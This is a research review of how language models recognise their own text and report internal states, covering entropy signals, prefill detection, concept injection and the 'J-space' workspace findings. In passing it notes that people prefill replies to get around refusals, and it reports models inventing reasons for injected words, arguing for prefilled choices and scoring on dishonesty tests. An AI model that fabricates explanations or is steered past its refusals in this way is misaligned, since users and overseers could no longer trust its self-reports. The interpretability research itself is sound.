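A model's activations can contain evidence about who wrote a text that doesn't appear in its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) had models summarise news articles and trained a simple classifier on their activations to distinguish these summaries from human ones. The classifier separated the two well, even when the summaries were very short. Since the comparison was with human writers, it may have detected machine-written prose in general rather than the particular model's. A better test would compare several models on the same questions and wouldn't depend on their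 answers about authorship.

### Surprise and entropy

Asvin G. and Lindsey's test uses two quantities that any language model's probabilities provide. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before it appeared:

S(token) = −log p(token)

Entropy is the model's uncertainty before the token appears. To compute it, one multiplies the surprise of every possible token by that token's probability and adds up the results:

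H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over all tokens v

With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats. Suppose a model has just read "The sky was" and gives nonzero probability to only three continuations.

| Token | Probability | Surprise (nats) | Probability × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| grey | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| green | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.80 |

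The entropy is 0.80 nats. At a temperature of 1, which leaves these probabilities unchanged, the model will write "blue" 70% of the time, "grey" 20% and "green" 10%. The average surprisal of the words it writes is also 0.80 nats, because the calculation is the same.

Another writer's words will usually give the model a different average surprise. For someone who uses the three words 30%, 40% and 30% of the time, the average is 1.44 nats. For someone who always writes "blue", it is 0.36. A model that tracked the difference between surprise and entropy over a page would therefore have good evidence about whether it had written the page. Low surprise alone would be poor evidence, since a famous passage that the model has memorised is also unsurprising.

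### More certainty on its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models' output entropy is three to four times lower on their own text than on other text, across model families and sizes. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. At 0.02 nats the next token is almost certain, while 1.74 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 5.7 equally likely tokens.

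That comparison exaggerates the effect of authorship, because a chat reply also differs from a web page in subject, style and formatting. In a more controlled test, five models from different developers, including Llama, answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work or what causes earthquakes. Llama then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without chat formatting. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and placing text in the assistant's turn lowered it further.

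Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama's answers were simply easier to predict by having each of the five models read the answers from all five. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own text, so no single model's answers were the most predictable for all five.

The gap in entropy between a model's own text and other models' text depends on the model's size. For models with about 2 billion weights, entropy was about the same on their own text or slightly higher. The gap grew through the 8- and 30-billion classes, and at about 70 billion, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text. For a large model, reading other models' text is therefore like having roughly 10% to 50% more equally likely tokens to choose from. This effect is modest compared with the threefold or fourfold difference, but it is the part that authorship is most likely to explain.

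When Asvin G. and Lindsey told all five models to answer as a pirate or a scientist, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Llama's entropy was lower when the same character wrote and read a text, and lowest when that character was the default assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a follow-up, found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could also identify its own writing very accurately when asked, from only a sentence or two. The paper describes this ability as recognition of the assistant character, since post-training mainly shapes that character.

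"Recognition" may be too strong a word for the entropy result. A model's own text is, by construction, the kind of text to which it assigns high probability, so familiarity could make its predictions more certain even if nothing in the network represents who wrote the text. The result is relevant to introspection because of the signal that seems to drive it.

### From surprise to certainty

Surprise depends on the model's earlier prediction as well as the text, so two models reading the same page can have different levels of surprise. If the network computes this quantity and uses it, it contains a simple measurement of its own processing.

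To see what surprise does, Asvin G. and Lindsey held a context fixed, recorded the entropy H, appended one token and recorded the new entropy H′. They repeated this with tokens from likely to unlikely, so that only the last token changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the excess surprise, which is how much more surprising the token was than expected from the model's predictions, relative to H. The slope a measures how strongly the model's entropy responds to excess surprise, and β is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

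Asvin G. and Lindsey fitted the line in three settings: the finished Llama in a chat, the finished Llama reading web text, and the base model reading web text. The slope, a, was similar in all three, but β was strongly negative in chat and near zero in both web settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.3, β is −0.4 in chat and 0 on web text, and entropy starts at 1 nat. After a token with a surprise of 1 nat, entropy would fall to 0.6 in chat and stay at 1 on web text. A token with a surprise of 2 nats would instead bring it to 0.9 in chat and 1.3 on web text.

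As the three-word example shows, excess surprise averages zero when a model samples its own words at temperature 1. With β near zero, the line predicts that a base model's entropy will stay level as it writes at that temperature. It predicts that entropy will fall at low temperatures, which favour unsurprising tokens, and rise at high ones. The Llama base model showed all three patterns when it continued web text. The response to surprise therefore exists before post-training, and post-training adds the steady drop in chat. But the two fits on the finished model don't isolate the effect of formatting, because the chat contexts and web passages also differ in content.

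Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama uses a representation of surprise, since a correlation between surprise and later entropy doesn't show that it does. They sorted the model's activations by the surprise of the latest token, averaged them within each group, and steered the model towards one average or another. Steering towards low surprise lowered output entropy and steering towards high surprise raised it, by roughly as much as the difference in surprise between the groups.

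They also steered the network's representation of its own entropy, which they could read from the activations just as easily. Steering across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. Llama's activations thus encode at least two readable facts about its own uncertainty, but only one of them has much effect on what it does next.

The directions that represent entropy and surprise also depend on who wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey kept Llama and the chat format fixed but replaced the assistant's replies with ones from a much smaller Qwen model. The directions for Llama's own replies were nearly perpendicular to those for Qwen's. This suggests that the network treats its own replies as a different kind of input, although the replies may also differ in quality because of the gap in model size. How the network distinguishes them is unknown.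 It may use style, the assistant's character, the plans it has stored, or a mixture.

### When the difference appears in training

To find out which training stage produces the effect, Asvin G. and Lindsey had each public checkpoint of OLMo-3-32B read its own answers and those of the five other models.

| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without chat formatting |
|---|---|---|
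| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy on its own text | Higher entropy on its own text |
| After DPO | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the largest increase in the gap |

OLMo begins to recognise its own writing during supervised fine-tuning, two stages before reinforcement learning, the stage at which it trains on replies it has just generated. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both used responses from elsewhere, and together they were enough to produce the effect in every format. This is strong evidence, at least for OLMo, against the simplest form of the own-outputs hypothesis, that a model learns to recognise its writing only by practising on it. The ability to detect injected concepts also appears before this practice, at the DPO stage.

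Asvin G. and Lindsey propose a cascade instead. Training on assistant turns makes the model more confident about what the assistant will write, so more of the tokens in its own replies are unsurprising. The mechanism inherited from the base model responds to unsurprising tokens by lowering entropy, which makes the next tokens even less surprising, and the process repeats. Another model's reply interrupts this process because it contains more tokens that this model wouldn't have chosen. The cascade doesn't require a reward for recognising anything or examples of the model's own writing. They present it as a possibility and don't claim to have shown that it happens.

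Part of the trend across checkpoints may come from changes in the text itself. Each checkpoint reads its own output, and if DPO and reinforcement learning make OLMo's prose more uniform, any model might predict it more easily. The comparison of the five finished models checked for this by having each model read all the others' answers, but the comparison of OLMo's stages didn't. The larger gap after reinforcement learning could therefore reflect better recognition, more uniform prose or both.

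The order of the stages also makes it unclear what reinforcement learning contributed. OLMo already showed the effect before reinforcement learning began, and nobody gave a second copy the same amount of extra training on another model's replies. The added gap might come from training on OLMo's own outputs, or from more training of any kind.

### Words that the model did not choose

The hypothesis is that a model both recognises text as familiar and knows what it meant to say. One sign of the latter is that finished models settle on a topic before they start writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. The finished model chose from a much narrower range of topics than the base model did.

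Interrupting such a choice measurably raised Llama's entropy. In one test, Llama was given the open request for a food, and its reply was prefilled with the opening words it gives when asked to describe haggis. Its entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed the request about haggis, even though Llama had written those words itself. This happened in all eight domains. In the base model the effect was reversed, perhaps because the opening narrowed a choice that was still wide open.

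Lindsey tested more directly whether a model consults its earlier intentions. Lindsey gave a Claude model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When the user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" while the model processed the original sentence, before the prefilled word, Claude often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason why it had come to mind.

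The test used 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Lindsey measured how much the matching injection reduced the rate of apologies, compared with no injection or an injection of a random concept, whichever gave fewer apologies. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reduction, and many other models showed a smaller one. As a control, Lindsey moved the injection to the user's follow-up question. This did not produce a similar effect, so the concept has to be active before the word that the model is judging, not just while the model answers.

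Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads" could check whether a word was intended. These attention heads would compare a word in the assistant's turn with an earlier representation of what the assistant was likely to say. The query would carry the word that appeared and the key the intended word, and a poor match would mark the word as unintended. Lindsey offers this as a natural candidate but hasn't identified such heads in Claude.

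A check of this kind could develop without training on the model's own outputs. Knowing whether a token was likely helps a model predict what follows in any text, as the base model's response to surprise shows. Post-training may add another use, because people often prefill a model's replies to get around its refusals, and a model that notices the prefill can change how it continues. Learning this second use requires examples with someone else's words in the assistant's turn, which a model trained only on its own replies would never see.

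The injection result has another possible explanation. Lindsey distinguishes a model that recalls its earlier intention from one that works out afresh what it would have said, and notes that there are many possibilities in between. Injecting "bread" over a sentence about a clock might change what the model associates with the sentence. When asked about its answer, the model could reread the altered representation and conclude that "bread" was reasonable. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't replaced the words, but it could still have changed their associations. In either case, the model's judgment depends on earlier activations that a reader of the transcript can't see, which makes this one of the better candidates for introspection in ordinary use.

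### A separate route to the verdict

Asvin G. and Lindsey found evidence that Llama-3.1-70B reports a prefill through a mechanism other than the surprise signal. They had expected that the signal might also serve this purpose, because a prefilled opening is surprising and the simplest mechanism would be for the model to use that surprise to answer.

They told Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. Llama had to answer a question, examine its answer and end with a verdict of prefilled or not prefilled. While it did so, they edited the key-value cache, replacing the stored keys and values at the positions of the user's message with those from a paired message. For instance, they replaced the entries from "Think of a food" with those from "Describe haggis".

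When Llama had freely chosen a food, the swap made haggis look like the topic Llama should have written about, and Llama wrongly reported a prefill. The swap caused this error in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to begin it. The opposite test used five domains in which Llama reliably detected a prefill, giving the "prefilled" verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When a swap made the stored request match the prefilled topic, that probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

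The swap still worked when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it only after Llama had finished its answer and was about to examine it. Llama therefore seems to compare the request with the reply when it reaches its verdict, whereas surprise affects entropy continuously while the model reads and writes. To check whether the comparison used the surprise signal anyway, they split the swap's effect on the attention layers' output into two parts. Applying only the part along the directions that represent surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, while applying only the remaining part reproduced the full effect.

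The swap may be weaker evidence about intentions than it seems, because the cache entries for the user's message store the request as well as any plan for answering it. Once Llama's cache contains a request to describe haggis, a reply about pizza is a bad answer to the apparent question, and any reader who saw the two together would be suspicious. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on a comparison with stored activations, not on surprise, but it doesn't distinguish a memory of the request from a memory of what Llama had intended to say. Lindsey's experiment is better in this respect because the request stays the same.

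Frontier models show a similar separation in behaviour. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' replies to questions about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. Some models could tell when asked, but most rarely mentioned the inserted text unprompted. Models called the text foreign mainly based on its style, but whether they returned to their usual answer depended mainly on whether the text contradicted their preference. They often returned to it without calling the text foreign. In longer transcripts, models also relied on superficial clues, such as leftover formatting tags or whether the task had succeeded. A model may therefore answer "did you write this?" correctly by using the same evidence as an outside reader.

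### What a great deal of practice has not taught

Current frontier models have had far more training on their own outputs than OLMo. If such training produced general self-knowledge, these models should have a good deal of it. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, tested recent Claude and OpenAI models without the system prompt that normally tells them their name. The models correctly identified their model family, but not their version or size class. Their estimates of their own abilities were also inaccurate. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI.

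Variengien then gave the models access to the web and to coding tools so that they could test themselves. Their estimates barely changed, and most of the change came from the models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date. Variengien suggests that their self-image comes more from information about older models in the training data than from their own behaviour, despite millions of reinforcement learning episodes on very hard tasks. Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, but other work is consistent with them. Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, concluded that a lack of awareness of their own capabilities hinders AI agents.

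A model that gets its version name wrong could still detect its own internal states, so the mistake is weak evidence about introspection. A model can learn its name only from text, because nothing in its activations is labelled "Opus 5.5". *Some models don't identify with their official name* gives two plausible reasons for mistakes. Early assistants' training data had hardly any examples of assistants other than ChatGPT, and training on another model's outputs can transfer that model's identity.

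The misjudged abilities are stronger evidence, because a model's own successes and failures are directly relevant to them. Even so, reinforcement learning does little to teach a model its track record. When a reply succeeds, training makes similar replies more likely, but it doesn't store the episode for the model to recall later or reward the model for predicting whether it would succeed. So a model could become much better at a task without describing itself any differently. Variengien's finding therefore makes it unlikely that practice on a model's own outputs leads to general self-knowledge, but it leaves open whether practice improves a narrower skill, such as detecting that the last few words don't fit a plan.

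Even training that does reward such predictions may teach something narrower than it appears to. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' real accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how concentrated a model's answers were on one option, so a model that is confidently wrong will predict success. The models learned to report this concentration, which is closely related to entropy, early in training, and the ability carried over to new datasets. Reporting their own certainty was apparently easier to learn than judging whether it was justified.

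### What on-policy training might still add

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. If a reply includes "I'm not sure about this", the phrase describes the uncertainty of whoever wrote it, while the model being trained may be certain.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) ran into a version of this problem when training models to report quantities from their own processing. The correct answers depend on the weights, which change with every training step, so answers computed beforehand gradually become wrong. A model trained on outdated answers has to report states that don't occur in its network, and it can improve only by guessing from the surrounding text, which would teach causal bypassing. The researchers therefore computed the correct answers from the current model throughout training, first for questions built from templates and then for conversations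 the model had generated.

Ordinary reinforcement learning includes no such answers about internal states, but it does score the current model's replies. If a model writes that it is unsure when its internal uncertainty is high, and is rewarded for avoiding a mistake, the update strengthens a link between that phrase and the model's internal state. Training on its own outputs could therefore connect existing signals to words, even if it didn't create the signals. The reward would have to depend on whether the expressed doubt was justified, because a grader that only preferred modest-sounding answers would teach the model to sound modest whether or not it was uncertain.

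Practice might matter most in long tasks where a model uses tools. Its own words then alternate with web pages, files and program output, and it could go off task if it mistook outside text for its own plan. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested only simple questions, on models well behind the frontier, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning produces a different kind of self-recognition from the one they measured. In their data, reinforcement learning strengthened the effect most outside the assistant's turn, where no formatting marks the words as the model's own.

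## Do models have one general representation of their own state, or many narrow checks?

Llama-3.1-70B seems to use one signal to adjust its certainty as it reads its own writing and a different one to report a prefill. It is an open question whether self-reports usually rely on separate signals like this. A model might keep a general record of what it is processing and use it to answer any question about its state. Or it might have many separate circuits that each developed for some other purpose and can answer one kind of question. Lindsey calls separate circuits the most prosaic explanation of the injection results, and adds that a general record is possible but that those experiments provide no evidence for it.

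The two views imply different origins. If a model has one general representation of its own state, training only had to reward that representation, which could then have supported many kinds of self-report. If the model has separate circuits instead, the origin of each would need its own explanation, and the model could gain one kind of self-knowledge without the others.

### How researchers found the J-space

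The best evidence for a general representation comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The idea of a global workspace comes from a neuroscience theory that a person becomes aware of whatever enters a shared store in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar store in the models by searching for representations that the model could put into words.

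Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change inside the network affects the words the model may produce later. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, in which each entry gives how far one output number moves when one input number changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream at the top of the network, at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), and then by the model's usual output matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. In any single context an activation may favour a word for some local reason, and averaging over many contexts removes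 most of that. The logit lens leaves out J(ℓ) altogether, which works near the output but reads little in earlier layers.

The J-lens assigns each token a direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. It holds readable content only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers the readouts are mostly noise, and in later layers they show the next token.

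### What passes through it

When Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the J-lens readout, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

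If the record is general, the same swap should work whatever the question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the size of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout.

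Other processing bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered as if it had read French when asked which language the passage was in, or for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Similarly, a model that breaks lines at a fixed width has to track the length of the current line, but that number appears in the J-space only when a question requires it.

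### Self-reports and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the injection experiment. They told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought, and prefilled its reply with a claim that it had detected one. With nothing injected, the model's first choice for the concept was "elephant", which was already near the top of the J-lens readout while the model read the user's message. When they injected the direction for another word, such as "lightning", over the user's message, the model named that word on most trials, and only at the point in the reply where the name belonged.

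They then made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance but produced almost as many correct names as the J-lens directions themselves. The remainder produced few correct names, even at several times the strength, and almost none when the researchers held the concept's J-space values at their normal level. The remainder therefore seems to work mainly by recreating the concept inside the J-space.

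Certain attention heads carry J-space content from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues picked the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that copy it most strongly and faithfully, and called them broadcast heads. With these heads switched off, the model reported the injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off random heads in the same layers didn't reduce the rate. On ordinary text, switching off the broadcast heads changed the model's top choice for the next token at only 5% of positions.

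These results show that one system carries the content of several kinds of report. They provide less evidence about how a model notices an injection, because the prefill already included a claim of detection, and the Gemma circuit handles detection and naming at different stages. Noticing might bypass the J-space, since Sonnet detected the anomalous French sentence without relying on the J-space's record of the passage's language, and detecting an injected vector may be a similar task. Repeating Lindsey's yes-or-no question with the J-space removed would test this.

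A record of what the model may talk about also differs from a record of the model's own state. "Spider" in the J-space represents spiders, while a metacognitive representation would have to be closer to "a thought about spiders". A few readouts come closer. When Sonnet copied a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits, the J-lens showed "orange", and at earlier layers "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused". But the prompt had asked the model to concentrate, so these words may describe the instruction. Gurnee and colleagues say that explicit metacognitive content isn't the norm.

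### Why training might build a shared record

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, includes an argument from first principles by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. To compute (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a network has to store the 7 somewhere. Many circuits produce results like this and many others use them, so Nanda argues that it is efficient for them all to share one direction per concept.

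It is less obvious why that direction should line up with a word, since any direction would work if all the circuits used the same one. Nanda's best guess is that some of the circuits that use a concept lead the model to say it. Another of Nanda's hypotheses is that each training text reinforces a somewhat arbitrary direction, and over many texts these cancel out, while the direction tied to the output word recurs and accumulates. In that case, training to predict text rewarded a shared format for intermediate results but did not reward self-report. The format happens to be close enough to words that the model can say what is in it.

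Gurnee and colleagues found that the base model already has a working J-space, which fits this account. They don't know when in pretraining it forms. Post-training changed whose reactions appear there. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. While reading that sentence, the post-trained model had "unsafe" and "dangerous" in its J-space, while the base model had "pain" and "now".

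The finished model's J-space also contains reactions to its own behaviour, and these may not appear in its output. When Gurnee and colleagues prefilled a choice that went against Sonnet's stated preference, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model still argued for the prefilled choice in 88% of cases. In another test, they told the finished and base models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, and the concept appeared in both J-spaces anyway. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared on 93% of the finished model's trials and 17% of the base model's. They tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but they haven't shown that the failure causes these words, since the instruction alone might.

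A training experiment on Haiku 4.5 shows one way such content can get into the J-space. The researchers cut off transcripts of the model at work, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. In later tests that didn't ask it to reflect, words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared in its J-space more often, and its dishonesty score on a test about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the ethics-related directions brought the score back up to 0.22. Training a model on what to say when asked to reflect can therefore also change what it represents at other times. Ordinary post-training, which includes questions to the assistant about itself, might have a similar effect.

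### Machinery for other minds

Lindsey suggests that models may have learned to report thoughts by modelling the characters in their training text. Novels, interviews and forum posts are full of people who hide their beliefs or talk about them. A model predicts such text better if it represents what each person is thinking and can work out what that person would say about it. Post-training adds another character, the Assistant, and the model could apply the same mechanism to it.

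Some evidence suggests that models use some of the same mechanisms for the Assistant and other characters. Sofroniew and colleagues, whose work Gurnee and colleagues review, found that the same internal directions encode an emotion whether the text attributes it to the user, a third person or the Assistant. When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space in Sonnet 4.5, the model's language became detached and mechanical, both when it described its own stream of consciousness and when it described someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years.

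It is harder to see how machinery for modeling characters could support introspection, because a reader can infer a character's thoughts from the text, but no text reveals an injected vector. The machinery would give the model real access to its own state only if its representation of what the Assistant is thinking also reflected what the network is computing to produce the Assistant's words. That is plausible, because the network presumably uses this representation to choose those words, but it hasn't been shown. If the model uses the same machinery for itself and others, it should also be unsure whose thought it has detected. At many layers, Qwen3-235B was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself, which fits this prediction, but a tendency to agree with odd suggestions would also explain it.

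### What the critics dispute

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, writing for Eleos AI Research in the same commentary, come closest to addressing whether models have one record of their own state or many. They distinguish a privileged *set* of representations, which happen to be reportable and widely used, from a privileged *stream*, in which shared mechanisms determine what enters and what effects it has. In a set, some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little connection between them. Butlin and colleagues think the evidence is strong for a set and suggestive for a stream.

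Their main reason is that the J-lens selects representations for their influence on future words, so representations with nothing else in common could all pass. The paper's evidence for a limited capacity also depends on the lens. When Sonnet read a long list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the readout at a time, but the lens misses concepts that have no single-token name, so the true number could be higher. The broadcast heads are some evidence for a stream, but the researchers chose them by average scores, so each head might carry only part of the J-space. No one has yet explained how anything gets into the J-space.

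Nanda believes models have some working memory of this kind, and reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. However, swaps had only a weak effect on what Qwen said it was thinking of, and the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model. In the two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that pairs such as France and Paris are so closely related in the network that those questions didn't require two steps.

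Two mathematical papers support the worry that the J-space partly reflects the lens itself. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens is biased towards "coherent" features, roughly those along which a small disturbance grows in a consistent way. They argue that this bias explains the earlier results and take no position on whether it has anything to do with a workspace. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives the lens as an average over the outputs a model is likely to produce. The division into early and late layers, however, doesn't depend on a particular choice of data. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found it in Qwen3-VL-8B even with a lens fitted on one prompt.

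Other critics object to the name. Tait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, argues that the J-space is clearly not a global workspace and that the paper claims only "workspace-like" features. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, Erik Hoel calls it an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also complains that the definition of a workspace keeps little beyond what naturally goes with being reportable. A general record of a model's own state wouldn't have to be conscious or match the brain's architecture, so most of these objections don't affect the hypothesis that models have one. The objection about reportability does, because if researchers choose representations that lead to words, we should expect reports to depend on them. The finding that models also use these representations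 in silent reasoning is more informative.

### How a model decides whether it knows a name

The best-understood narrow check detects whether a name is familiar. It runs alongside the recall of facts, which Nanda explains with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the word "Jordan", the network combines the two names and uses its MLPs much like a database to retrieve basketball, Chicago and whatever else it has stored about him. This happens before the network processes the words that show which fact is needed.

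Lindsey and colleagues traced the familiarity check in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When a user asks the model a question, "can't answer" features are active by default. A familiar name activates "known" features that suppress them. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known" features, so the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers switched those features on anyway, the model made up an answer about Batkin. The circuit resembles the one in Gemma that detects injections, since both produce a "no" by default unless other features suppress it.

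Lindsey later wrote that the familiarity mechanism appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. One can therefore succeed when the other fails. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised the name but couldn't recall a paper of his, and named a famous one he didn't write. The answer "I don't know who that is" depends on whether the name was familiar, even though it sounds like a report on a failed search of memory. It fails the grounding criterion as a report about the facts, but may pass as a report about familiarity.

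Training favours a narrow check for whether a name is familiar. In pretraining, a plausible guess is usually the best continuation, because people who write about an obscure footballer seldom say they don't know the player. Post-training penalises invented answers, so the model has to learn when to decline to answer. Suppose it can recall the requested fact for 95% of familiar names and 1% of unfamiliar ones. If it answered only when the name was familiar, it would nearly always be right to answer or decline, and also checking what it had recalled would improve its decisions very little.

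Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, identified directions in Google's Gemma 2 models that separate known from unknown athletes, films, cities and songs. The directions came from the base model, but steering the chat model along them changed whether it declined to answer. Fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing representation of familiarity to a new behaviour. The evidence from OLMo suggests that something similar happens with injected thoughts, where pretraining produces a signal and preference training teaches the model to deny them by default.

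Models' uncertainty about their answers also seems to be divided up. Among the early studies that Lindsey reviews, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on suitably presented questions (answers given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time), and that fine-tuned models could predict whether they knew an answer. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words. Newer work suggests that several separate quantities are involved, rather than a single record of how sure the model is. On unfamiliar subjects, the models that Yax and colleagues trained reported how concentrated their answers were rather than whether they were right. In Llama, surprise affected later certainty far more than the network's record of its own entropy did.

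These signals might still converge in the J-space before the model puts them into words. Dehaene and Naccache's list of what researchers have not yet documented there includes confidence and the boundary between what a model knows and doesn't know.

### Telling thoughts from text

Lindsey explains two other experiments with ordinary attention, though they are often taken as signs that models have a general representation of their own state. In the first, Claude read a sentence while Lindsey injected the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", over the same tokens. Lindsey asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about, and a model passed if it got both right. All the models scored well above chance over 50 pairs of sentences and words, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best, so the injection hadn't simply replaced the text. However, the Opus models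 did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

Lindsey proposes that different attention heads retrieve the two answers. To repeat a line, the model may use heads in early layers, where the residual stream still mostly encodes the input text. To answer a question about its thoughts, it may use heads in later layers, where the residual stream encodes more abstract concepts. The two kinds of information might also be in the same layers, along different directions. In either case, the model only has to connect the word "think" to the right heads, and it chooses mechanisms to suit instructions in every task.

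In the second experiment, Lindsey told the model to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing out a sentence. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations on the sentence matched the "aquariums" vector. The match was stronger than the baseline, which was the match with other words. When the model was told *not* to think about aquariums, the match was weaker but still above the baseline. Promising a reward for thinking about the word raised the match about as much as an instruction did. In some models, including Opus 4 and 4.1, the match faded to the baseline by the last layer, so the word had almost no effect on the output.

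Some attention heads probably attend to earlier words fairly indiscriminately, which would carry "aquariums" forward whatever the instruction. Lindsey proposes a circuit that marks how much attention a piece of text should get, which would explain why the instructions have different effects. The circuit may have developed to handle requests to talk about a topic, and silent thinking may use the same marks. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

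Gurnee and colleagues found that instructions can also make a model do a calculation without writing it out. When Sonnet was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, "nine" appeared in the J-lens readout and then, at higher layers, "seven". Similar instructions couldn't change the part of the representation outside the J-space. These results favour a common store that instructions can act on. The control is imprecise, though, because mentioning a concept in the prompt could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it.

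Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), whose models learned to label sentences by their own activations, also found that the models could shift those activations along a chosen direction when given labelled examples. Lindsey objects that the examples also show the model what kind of text to produce, so the shift may be a by-product of preparing to write it. The objection could apply even when someone else supplies the words, because the model may still be preparing its own. Lindsey accepts that the aquarium experiment has a similar weakness, although its prompt says that the model needn't write anything about the word.

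Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their activations. That is consistent with the J-space being small, but it doesn't show that the part models can monitor is the J-space.

### What would decide between them

Opus 4.1 is best at detecting an injected thought, and at telling an injected thought from text, when the injection is about two thirds of the way through the network. Making the model accept a prefilled word as intended works best with an injection slightly past halfway, and does not work with one at the two-thirds layer. Lindsey infers that introspection relies on several mechanisms, used in different contexts.

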